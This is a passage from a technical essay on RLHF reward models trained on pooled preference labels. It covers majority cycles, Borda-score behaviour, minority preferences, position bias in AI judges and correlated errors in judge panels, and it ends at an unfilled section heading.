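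*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops a test for fixed-score models with any chosen noise distribution, subject to some technical conditions. The test fits scores to half of the data and measures how far the other half departs from the predictions. It rejects the fixed-score model if this departure is larger than in 95% of simulations from fixed-score models.

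When Makur and Singh applied the test to the most frequently compared models in Chatbot Arena, about 10% of random splits exceeded the threshold when the group of models was small, and about 60% did when it had 21 models. The results were similar for logistic and normal noise, so the choice between them doesn't explain the misfit. But Makur and Singh kept track of which answer appeared first, so a habit of favouring the first answer would also count as misfit. Tang and colleagues removed this effect by randomly reversing the order of half the comparisons.

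*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) looked directly for violations of transitivity in a selection of Chatbot Arena models and found that the observed win rates violated the weak, moderate and strong forms. One triple, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, violated the weak and moderate forms. Even so, one model beat all the others. A single triple of observed win rates is modest evidence of a true cycle, because chance can reverse a narrow majority.

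None of these results shows that voters disagree about particular answers. Each model in Chatbot Arena is a category of answers, so the problem with sorting responses into categories applies here too. If one pair of models receives more coding questions and another pair receives more requests for poems, voters with identical preferences could produce a cycle.

There is much less evidence about cycles among answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested a model on four datasets of cyclic preferences, of 216 to 363 examples each. Its researchers constructed the cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They used different criteria for different pairs, for example preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. The datasets can show whether a model can learn cycles, but not how often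 human majorities form them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that cycles and conflicting labels cluster in the more subjective and contentious tasks, which make up about a quarter of its preference pairs. Its pipeline corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a reward model trained to match human judgments. This may remove mistakes, but it can also remove evidence of persistent disagreement. The edited data would then be more likely to pass a strict test, even if the annotators' preferences hadn't changed.

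## What does a reward model trained on pooled labels represent?

A reward model trained on pooled labels ranks answers by how often annotators prefer each one to the alternatives, whether or not the annotators share a utility. This assumes that every pair has the same number of labels and that the model can give each answer any score. Without a shared utility, the model can rank an answer above one that most annotators prefer to it, and adding an answer that nobody likes best can change the order of the others.

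In the snack totals, for example, A wins 84% of its comparisons with B and 61% of those with C. The average of the two, 72.5%, is A's Borda score.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 84% | 61% | 72.5% | 0.92 |
| C | 39% | 42% | – | 40.5% | 0 |
| B | 16% | – | 58% | 37% | −0.10 |

The fitted reward ranks C above B, although 58% of people chose B over C. From these scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that only 47.5% would choose B. B has a single score to fit its comparisons with both A and C, and it loses so heavily to A that its average win rate falls below C's.

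### Why the scores follow the Borda score

Write S(t) for the Bradley–Terry share of an answer that leads its rival by t points, so that S(r(y) − r(z)) is the predicted share for answer y against answer z. For each pair, the derivative of the training loss with respect to r(y) is the predicted share minus the observed share. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero over all of y's opponents:

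Σ S(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y,z), summing over every z except y

The model therefore gets each answer's average win rate exactly right, even if it gets every individual pair wrong.

Two answers don't face quite the same opponents, since neither faces itself. To correct for this, add one-half to both sides, as if each answer had tied with itself. The left side becomes F(r(y)), where

F(t) = Σ S(t − r(z)), summing over every answer z

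F is now the same function for every answer, and it rises with t. So if one answer has a higher Borda score than another, its reward must be higher too.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought this result to RLHF, but the mathematics is older. Halpern and colleagues trace the first equation to Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, although all of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. In the 2023 version, the shares can come from any mixture of tastes, noise and labelling criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues call these influences *hidden context* because they affect the labels but are never given to the reward model as input.

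They also interpret the Borda score in terms of average rank. If each annotator ranked all the answers from worst to best, an answer's Borda score would depend only on its average rank. Two annotators who give an answer the same rank contribute equally to its score, even if one is nearly indifferent and the other cares a great deal.

Later work extends the result beyond reward models. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. An answer's implicit score depends on how much training raises its probability relative to the starting model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that these scores also follow the Borda order. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the Bradley–Terry scores on leaderboards such as Chatbot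 Arena do too.

### A majority cycle gives a flat reward

In Condorcet's example, each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other. All three Borda scores are therefore 50%, and the rewards are equal. Every annotator has a strict favourite, but annotators who chose by coin toss would produce the same rewards.

The cost in predictive accuracy is small. Training loss is usually measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A forecaster who knew the pooled shares would predict two-thirds for the winner of each pair and have an average loss of 0.637 nats. The flat reward predicts one-half, which gives 0.693. The difference is

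(2/3) log[(2/3) / (1/2)] + (1/3) log[(1/3) / (1/2)] ≈ 0.057 nats per comparison

No other set of scores gives a lower loss. The average loss is also 0.693 with the coin-tossers, which is the lowest possible in that case. So the developer can't tell from the loss alone whether the model has missed a pattern.

A flat reward also has no effect on the language model. In the standard setup, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If all the rewards are equal, the factor is the same for every answer and the rescaling cancels it. A developer could therefore train on a million labels from people with firm preferences among these three answers without changing the language model.

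The reward is flat only if the dataset covers the three pairs equally. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a majority cycle to show how sensitive RLHF is to the comparisons in its dataset. Suppose nobody compares C with A. The remaining pairs form no cycle, so the model can fit both exactly by setting the reward gaps between A and B and between B and C to log 2 each, with A highest and C lowest. It then predicts that 80% of annotators prefer A to C, although two-thirds prefer C to A. If the missing pair were A and B instead, B would have the highest reward.

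### Slight majorities and strong minorities

Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators slightly prefer A to B, by one point of utility, and the other 40 strongly prefer B, by five points. If they all choose the answer they prefer, A gets 60% of the labels and its reward is 0.41 higher. But B's average utility is 1.4 points higher, because choosing B over A would make the first group lose 60 points in total and the second group gain 200.

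Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a realistic case of this kind. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. So the reward model learns to give this information a low score, even though the low-income minority may depend on it to see how they can afford college.

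The developer can't correct this from the labels. If the 60 preferred A by five points and the 40 preferred B by one, the labels would be identical, but A's average utility would be 2.6 points higher than B's. Any rule based only on the labels gives the wrong answer for one of these two populations.

Noise can carry some information about the strength of preferences, because people make fewer mistakes when they care more. If these annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the 60 who prefer A by one point would pick it only 73% of the time, while the other 40 would almost always pick B. A would then get 44% of the pooled labels, and B would have the higher reward. But this correction is unreliable. If the 60 preferred A by two points, A would get 53% of the labels and the higher reward, although B would still have the higher average utility.

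Shirali and colleagues prove that the order of average utilities can't, in general, be determined from anonymous labels. This holds for any continuous relation between utility differences and choice probabilities, even with only two answers and two types of user. For example, suppose that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, about 68% of them prefer A by one point, and the others prefer B by four. The pooled labels split 50/50, though B's average utility is 0.62 points higher. If A and B swap places, the labels still split 50/50, but A has the higher average. Collecting more labels wouldn't distinguish the two cases. To do that, the developer needs some information about the annotators, such as which labels came from the same person.

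Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward ranks answers correctly, by average utility, if annotators' departures from the average are independent and identically distributed across answers, except for some unusual distributions. These departures may be momentary noise or permanent tastes. The condition fails in the 60/40 example because opinions about A and B are not independent draws from one distribution.

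Average utility also has problems as a target. Calculating it requires assuming that a point of utility means the same for every annotator, and people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. A developer might therefore prefer the Borda score, as long as she doesn't describe it as a measure of how much good an answer does.

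Gölz and colleagues calculate the worst-case loss in average utility. They describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's comparisons, and ask how well real users do when a language model serves that mythical user. In their model, each annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with steepness β. When β is 5, she picks her best answer over her worst 99.3% of the time.

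If each annotator gives one comparison, then for every method there is some population in which the best possible average utility is at least β/2 times what the method achieves, or about 2.5 times when β is 5. When β is large, RLHF's worst-case ratio is at least about twice this minimum. If the language model has to stay close to its starting point, as it does in practice, RLHF's ratio can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on pairwise win rates without reducing them to scores, attains the best possible guarantee in both settings. These limits are for the least favourable populations, and typical losses could be much smaller.

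### The other answers in the comparison

An answer's Borda score depends on its opponents. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two put red first, then green, then blue. The other three put blue first, then red, then green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red gets seven votes, blue six and green two, so red has the highest reward. Yet blue beats each of the others by three votes to two.

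Red is ahead of blue only because of green, which nobody ranks first. All five annotators prefer red to green, but only three prefer blue to green. If the developer removes green, blue gets a higher reward than red.

When an option's score depends on which options it is compared with, annotators also have a reason to lie. If the three who like blue best claim to prefer green to red, blue keeps its six votes, green rises to five and red falls to four, so blue now has the highest reward. Each false ranking is consistent, so a random utility test can't detect the lie.

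With language models, the set of opponents depends largely on which answers happen to be sampled. Halpern and colleagues note that a model often produces many versions of the same answer that differ only in wording or length. Each additional version changes the mix of opponents and can change the rewards of unrelated answers. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, so that near-copies share the weight of a single answer. The developer must then decide how to measure similarity between answers.

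Changing how often each answer appears can have the same effect. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The first two answers appear equally often. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled opponents, the second answer has a higher Borda score than the first, which matches the order of their average utilities. If the third makes up 4%, the first answer scores higher. Users split almost evenly between the first two answers, so the few comparisons with the third determine the order. Even unlimited labels wouldn't remove this effect.

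The researchers then looked for the same sensitivity in real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated each question's options as the possible answers, estimated each group's utilities from how often its members picked each option, and calculated Borda scores from those utilities. In 306 questions, or 20%, changing how often each option appeared as an opponent could change the ranking, and in 136 of these it could change the top option. In half of the sensitive questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough.

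For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided them into Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. With even sampling, the third of the four options had the highest Borda score, though every group ranked it second or third. The last option, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability changed which option had the highest Borda score.

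Respondents in these surveys didn't compare the options in pairs, so the figures depend on the model used to turn responses into utilities. The figures suggest that the problem can arise with ordinary patterns of opinion, but they don't measure how often it affects RLHF datasets.

Compromises also tend to get high Borda scores. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score, winning 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other lengths. Their reward is only slightly higher, but training that optimizes strongly for reward can turn that small difference into a large change in what the language model writes.

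### When one function scores every answer

A real reward model converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and computes the score from that list. It therefore can't set each answer's score independently, and two answers with the same embedding must get the same score.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart divide the model's excess loss into two parts. The excess loss is the difference between the model's loss and that of a forecaster who knows every pooled share. In Condorcet's example, it is 0.057 nats.

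- The *embedding loss* comes from treating different answers as the same. It compares each pooled share with the average share over all the pairs that the embedding can't tell apart.
- The *agreement cost* is the remaining error, which comes from predicting those averages with a single score per embedding.

The agreement cost and the embedding loss always add up exactly to the total. In Condorcet's example, suppose the embedding merges A and C. B loses to A two-thirds of the time and beats C two-thirds of the time, so the merged answer wins half of its comparisons with B. Equal scores predict this rate perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is the full 0.057 nats. An embedding that separates all three answers has no embedding loss, but it makes the cycle visible, so the agreement cost is 0.057 nats.

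Dong and colleagues prove that part of this pattern is general. As an embedding becomes more detailed, a standard measure of its error can only fall, while a lower bound on the frequency of visible cycles can only rise. They tested this on three datasets of human preferences: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot conversations). On all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding gained dimensions. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

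The last finding is a warning about practical training, but it doesn't show that richer embeddings make a good fit impossible. If a larger embedding contains everything in a smaller one, a perfectly fitted reward can do at least as well as before without using the extra detail. Any rise in the total must then come from how the researchers fitted the scores.

The agreement cost also doesn't measure how much people agree. It is zero for the 105 consistent annotators whose pooled choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, although they hold six different rankings. It can be positive for annotators who share a utility if their noise distribution has a different shape from the one the model assumes. The Sushi results show that it also doesn't measure whether the data fit a random utility model, because pairwise shares taken from everyone's rankings of the same items always pass the random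 utility test.

Limiting the reward to a simple function of the embedding can cause more basic errors. When each answer's score can be set independently, an answer that every annotator prefers to another always gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so training may get a unanimous preference wrong in order to fit other comparisons better. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) avoids this by replacing the usual loss with linear programs. Every solution of the first program respects unanimous preferences, and reproduces the majority order whenever the majority preferences form a consistent one.

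### Predicting the pool and respecting majorities

Pooled rewards often predict pooled choices well, which is what their training loss measures. Even the flat reward in Condorcet's example correctly predicts that each answer wins half of its comparisons with a randomly chosen rival. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Tang and colleagues analysed, a single score per model predicted held-out votes slightly better than a separate win rate for each pair of models.

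Using a reward model to predict which of two drafts most users will pick requires that future choices come from a similar population and that the comparisons resemble those in the training data. It doesn't require a shared utility, or annotators who would give the same labels next week. A developer can check both conditions and test the predictions on new labels. But accurate predictions aren't enough to tell her which draft is better for users on average. Shirali and colleagues suggest treating a language model trained this way as a tool for making decisions, not as a representation of what the population values.

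A pooled reward can still come close to average utility in favourable cases. Shirali and colleagues tested this with the language model Llama-3-8B on a public dataset of chatbot answers. They replaced the human labels with choices by three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Because they had defined the utilities, they knew the true average. A reward model trained on anonymous labels ordered 89.6% of test pairs correctly, and DPO ordered 67.4% correctly. When they used only labels on which all three types agreed, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. Ignoring the differences between users therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points in each case, and most of DPO's errors had other causes. The results might be very different for users who differ in more than their taste for length.

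A reward model can predict pooled labels accurately and still be a poor guide for training. The original labels in that dataset came from two sets of instructions, with half of the comparisons judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and another on the whole dataset. They then tested whether each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots.

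| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise between two standards, and no annotator was asked to apply that compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of scores for each answer and favouring answers that score well even near the bottom of their range. One version reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. The range covers every kind of hidden context, including noise, so a wide range doesn't show that annotators disagree.

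Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend the standard method on different grounds. They argue that RLHF works well, even though its rewards can contradict majorities, because most datasets have only one label per pair. A second label would double the cost. If every pair of answers to a prompt has one label, each share is 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda score is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. If the labels put n answers in a consistent order, the first has n − 1 wins, the second n − 2, and so on, so the rewards follow the same order. If one answer beats all the others, it has the most wins and the highest reward.

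In this theorem, however, the "majority" for each pair is one person. Suppose three randomly chosen people each label one of the three snack pairs. The chance that all three labels match the population's majorities is 0.84 × 0.58 × 0.61, or about 30%. The chance that the labels form a cycle, which makes the reward flat, is 23%. The theorem guarantees only that the reward respects the labels in the dataset, and a single label per pair is weak evidence of what the population prefers.

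When each pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing them with the majority vote before training. The reward then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already convert their labels this way.

| Pooled labels | Order from the usual fit | Order after majority votes |
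|---|---|---|
| Snack totals | A, C, B | A, B, C |
| Five people and three colours | Red, blue, green | Blue, red, green |
| Condorcet's three groups | All equal | All equal |
| 60% slightly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B | A, B | A, B |

If the aim is to follow majorities, majority votes correct the order in the first two cases. They don't help with the cycle or with strong minorities. They also discard the size of each majority, so a 51% win counts as much as a unanimous one, and the fitted scores no longer predict how the pool will divide. A developer who trains on majority votes should keep the original vote shares if she also wants to forecast people's choices.

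## Does the argument hold when the annotators are AI models?

The argument also holds for AI models, because the proof about mixtures requires only consistent choosers in fixed proportions. The difference is that one AI model can be a mixture by itself, so a dataset with a single labeller may still not reflect a single utility.

A developer can build an AI-labelled pool in two ways. She can have several models judge every pair of answers, which resembles using a team of human annotators. Or she can have one model judge each pair many times, varying the instructions or letting the model sample its judgment at random.

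Suppose she takes the second route and uses three versions of the instructions, telling the model to pick the more accurate answer in the first, the clearer one in the second and the friendlier one in the third. The model ranks the answers A, B, C under the first version, B, C, A under the second and C, A, B under the third. If each version supplies a third of the labels for every pair, the totals match those of Condorcet's three groups. They pass the test and contain a majority cycle, even though one model produced all the labels. If she uses different versions for different pairs, the totals can fail the test, as they did when the Leeds and Lagos teams labelled different pairs.

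Random sampling has a closer link to random utility. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a number called a logit, and samples a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that this is the same as adding independent Gumbel noise to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. So if a model replies to a comparison with the single token "A" or "B", its choice on that one menu follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with logits as scores.

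That doesn't guarantee a pass, because a random utility test compares choices across menus, and the logit for an answer can change when the developer changes the rival answer, the order or the instructions.

### A judge that always picks the first answer

Consider a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first on the screen. It has no preference about content at all. The results depend entirely on how the developer arranges the pairs:

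| Arrangement | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(C,A) | Sum | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order each time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Pass |
| Always alphabetical | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Pass |
| A before B, B before C, C before A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Fail |

When the order is random, the totals look like those of a judge who finds the answers equally good. When it is alphabetical, they look like a unanimous ranking of A over B over C, which the Bradley–Terry model can fit arbitrarily closely by spreading the scores further apart. In the third arrangement, the same judge produces the largest possible violation.

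Larger menus don't expose this judge if the answers are shown in random order. Shuffling them amounts to drawing a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely, and the judge picks the top-ranked answer. Its choices therefore follow a random utility model, so they satisfy regularity and every Block–Marschak inequality.

Position bias can also hide real inconsistency. Suppose a judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when it attends to the content, but sometimes ignores the content and picks the first answer. If it attends to the content a third of the time and the order is random, each share around the loop is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The three shares sum to exactly 2, the most the test allows, so the data pass. A judge that ignored the content less often would fail.

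Randomising the order is still good practice, because it stops a judge's habit of favouring one position from favouring one answer over another. But the developer should record the order for each label. The developer can then easily spot a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first, which the totals alone would not show.

Real models have milder versions of this habit. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and level of risk. The models did worst on two checks. In one, both options were the same portfolio, so a model without position bias would give each label half the probability. In the other, the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the first two, which shouldn't affect the odds between them. The models did almost perfectly on others, which tested whether they preferred a portfolio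 with a higher return and lower risk and whether their pairwise choices were transitive.

The two results are compatible because position mostly changed the strength of a preference, not its direction. Suppose coming first adds one point to an option's logit. If the model is otherwise indifferent, this raises the chance that it picks the option from 50% to 73%. If it already prefers the option by five points, the chance rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%, a change too small to detect in most datasets.

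Buchanan and Foster also found that every model was risk-averse, but the degree varied between developers. Labels pooled from several companies' models would therefore mix different risk preferences, much like labels from people who disagree. The models in this study answered in one token without reasoning first, so the figures may not apply to models that reason at length.

### Several orderings in one model

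*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young, looks for mixtures inside individual models. The researchers gave seven models with publicly downloadable weights four tasks of fifty items each. Two tasks were matters of judgment (which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit), and two had correct answers (which of two cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life). They tested every model on all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four wordings of the prompt and both orders of each pair.

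The test measures how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity, averaged across all triples of items. It compares this shortfall with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated datasets where each share depends only on the gap between two scores. The researchers rejected this score-gap model in nearly all cases. To check whether the mixture of prompts was responsible, they repeated the test separately for each wording and order, and found excess violations for every AI model on every task.

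The size of the violations varied widely. The average shortfall was only 0.02 percentage points more than in the simulations for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, but about 9 points more for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

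The paper uses "random utility" in the narrow sense, so these rejections don't rule out passing the broad test. The mixture it proposes instead, which gives each language model up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores, would pass. For each comparison, the language model draws one set at random and then either follows its scores or, with some probability, picks either option with equal chance.

The researchers tested whether the extra sets of scores were useful by hiding all the labels for a fifth of the pairs, fitting the models to the rest and predicting the hidden shares. The mixture did at least as well as a single set of scores in most cases. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and cities.

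Better prediction doesn't show that a model contains several value systems. It took about three orderings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations. Denver, the 19th-largest US city, came third in two of them and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning a persistent mistake about particular items. If a mixture can describe mistakes about populations, it can also describe mistakes about which joke is funnier, where we have no correct answers to check against.

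The fitted orderings have other limits:

- **Recovery.** In simulations with known orderings, the method worked well with up to four and less well with five. It also failed when coin tosses dominated, or when there were many similar orderings. Two of the real fits came close to the maximum of five.
- **Assumptions.** The simulated data came from the same kind of mixture that the method fits. The simulations therefore can't show whether real choices have this form, and pairwise shares alone don't determine a mix of rankings.
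- **Unexplained violations.** In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method settled on a single ordering, although strong transitivity failed there too. Something else must explain those failures. Correlated noise is one candidate, and the researchers say they can't separate it from multiple orderings.

The researchers also had no independent evidence for the orderings, such as matching patterns in the models' written reasoning. The study is good evidence that one score per item is too simple for these models, but weaker evidence about what should replace it.

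### Choosing a watch

The broad test has more power on larger menus, and two recent models failed it. In November 2026, Chang and colleagues reported an experiment with 18 Apple Watches that differed in features such as size, colour and price. In the prompt, they told each model that it was spending its own money and had to pick exactly one watch. The 8,807 menus comprised all 153 pairs, all 816 triples and 3% of the menus of each larger size. The researchers put each menu to each model 2,000 times, in random order, for more than 17 million choices per model.

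| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest random utility model | 13.390 | 7.221 |
| 95% confidence interval | 11.942 to 14.836 | 5.453 to 8.988 |
| p-value | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences in choice shares across all the menus, so it grows with the number of menus. If the discrepancy were the same on every menu and came from choices moving from one watch to another, GPT-6 Luna's distance would correspond to moving about 10% of the choices on each menu, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's to about 5%. With 2,000 choices per menu, the standard error of a share is at most 1.1 percentage points, so chance can't account for violations this large.

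These failures rule out a fixed mixture of orderings as well as a single utility, because a fixed mixture would have passed. The menu itself must have affected how the models chose. A fixed mixture might still explain the choices in the other study.

A position habit of constant strength would not have caused the failures, because the order was random, but a habit that gets stronger on longer menus could have. Suppose a model always picks watch A over watch B when it sees only those two, but picks the first item 30% of the time from a menu of ten. Watch B is first in a tenth of that 30%, so it gets at least 3% of the choices from the long menu and none from the pair, which violates regularity. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened, and other effects of the menu could produce similar failures.

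### One utility that predicts most choices

Other work finds that a single utility describes a model's choices very well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from various countries or adopting different policies. The outcomes covered four topics, with 136 to 168 outcomes in each. For each model and topic, they set aside 5% of the pairs, fitted one utility per outcome to choices from the rest, and used those utilities to predict the choices they had set aside. The predictions were 94.4% accurate on average across the 28 fits, and 88.9% accurate in the worst fit.

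Some of these predictions were easy because the outcomes in three of the subjects included a number of lives saved, and the fitted utilities almost always ranked a larger number above a smaller one for the same group. Average accuracy was lowest for policies, where there were no numbers to compare, but it was still 92.1%. Also, 150 outcomes form 11,175 pairs, so an error rate of 5.6% over all of them would mean more than 600 wrong predictions.

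The researchers also set the sampling temperature to zero, so a model always gives its most probable reply. This removes most of the information that the stricter tests use. If we treat the snack totals as one model's choices, the model would always pick the majority winner at temperature zero, and the ranking A, B, C would predict every choice correctly. At normal temperature, with majorities of 84%, 58% and 61%, the same ranking would predict only 68% of its choices.

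As shown earlier, no fixed-score model fits these totals, but they pass the broad test on pairs. They could still fail it once choices from all three snacks are included. A single AI model could therefore produce all of these results, depending on the temperature, the menus and the condition the researcher checks. The actual studies also used different AI models and tasks, so there is even less reason to expect their results to agree.

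A fitted utility can also predict a model's choices accurately without guiding everything the model does. Zhou and Ackerman found that the fitted utility predicted choices between outcomes but not effort. They had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the work was the best. Blind AI judges preferred work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly to work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Work done under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time.

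### Orderings without stable amounts

A model can also rank options consistently and still give numbers that contradict each other. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models short descriptions of a customer's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For the first kind, the model had to give the most the customer would pay for an item. For the second, it saw two priced offers and had to say how much one price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

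The answers should be consistent with each other. If a model estimates that a customer would pay up to $400 for one flight and $340 for another, it should also estimate that the customer would be indifferent between them when the first costs $60 more. If it gives $90 as that price difference instead, both answers still rank the first flight higher, but no single set of dollar values fits both.

Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, and Ford and colleagues tested whether one set of values could fit the average answers. They ran nine tests per model, one for each of three customer descriptions in each of three domains. Five models failed all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. The typical error of the best-fitting values was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different design, so the larger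 errors may not be due to the domain itself.

When compared directly, the two kinds of question gave significantly different values in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Clear reversals, where the preferred offer changed with the kind of question, occurred in only 2% to 13%. This fits the portfolio study, where the direction of a preference was more stable than its strength.

A mixture of consistent customers can't explain the misfit if its proportions were the same for every question. Suppose that each time a model answered, it answered for one of several imagined customers, each with a fixed dollar value for every item. The average difference between two items' values equals the difference between their average values, so the averages would still fit together. The mixture would pass this test for the same reason that it passes a random utility test. So the kind of question must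 have changed the answers.

These errors may matter little to a developer who needs only a ranking, but they matter more if she uses the numbers as amounts, for instance to decide whether a better hotel room is worth another $100.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers sometimes use a panel of models to judge each answer, in the hope that their errors will cancel. This works well only if the errors are largely independent. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their combined vote carries roughly as much information as that of

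k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With no correlation this equals k, and with perfect correlation it equals one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't help much, because with an average correlation of ρ, any number of judges is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, or about 2.6 here.

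The items had known correct labels. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, which is 15% of those 341 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. About half of these shared errors came from labelling something a contradiction when it wasn't one.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat weaker correlations. Its ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. If ten independent judges agreed, the odds would be about a million to one in favor of their answer. With only 3.51 independent judges, the odds would be roughly 130 to one.

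Choosing a more varied panel may not solve the problem. The study found that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. On the UltraFeedback dataset, model family made a difference, but the ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones.

Correlated errors reduce the effective sample size in a random utility test. They make the observed share of votes for each option less certain than the number of votes suggests, although they don't change the long-run share. Suppose ten judges compare two systems' answers to 100 prompts, and the 1,000 votes split evenly. If the votes were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points. If each set of ten votes carries only as much information as 3.51 independent votes, the standard error is about 2.7 points. An analyst who uses the smaller standard error may reject a random utility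 model, or a Bradley–Terry model, when the violation is only chance. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows the same problem in a simpler test, where treating each vote, rather than each pair, as a separate observation could change the conclusion.

Agreement is also weak evidence that the judges share a standard. Ten judges that always pick the first answer will agree on every comparison if they all see the answers in the same order. If half of each pair's comparisons are then shown to all of them in reverse order, the judges will still agree every time, but each answer will get half the votes.

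Even judges that share a standard with each other may not share it with the people they replace. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human choices in the car dilemmas. Choices in the largest component, with 59% of the weight, tended to spare children and pregnant women. Those in a second, with 26%, tended to spare doctors, executives and others of high status, and the remaining 15% followed neither pattern. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68). A developer who replaced these people with copies of Gemma 4 31B would get much more agreement, but only because the data would no longer include the minority views.

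A panel of different models wouldn't necessarily restore those views, and it is hard to tell from a model's name what it would add. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B are from the same family, but their overall rankings in the car dilemmas were almost unrelated (correlation 0.06). Other pairs of models had similar overall rankings but disagreed on some of the orderings within them. Ford and colleagues recommend checking a model's preference judgments against those of real people where possible.

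## What further data would separate disagreement from noise?

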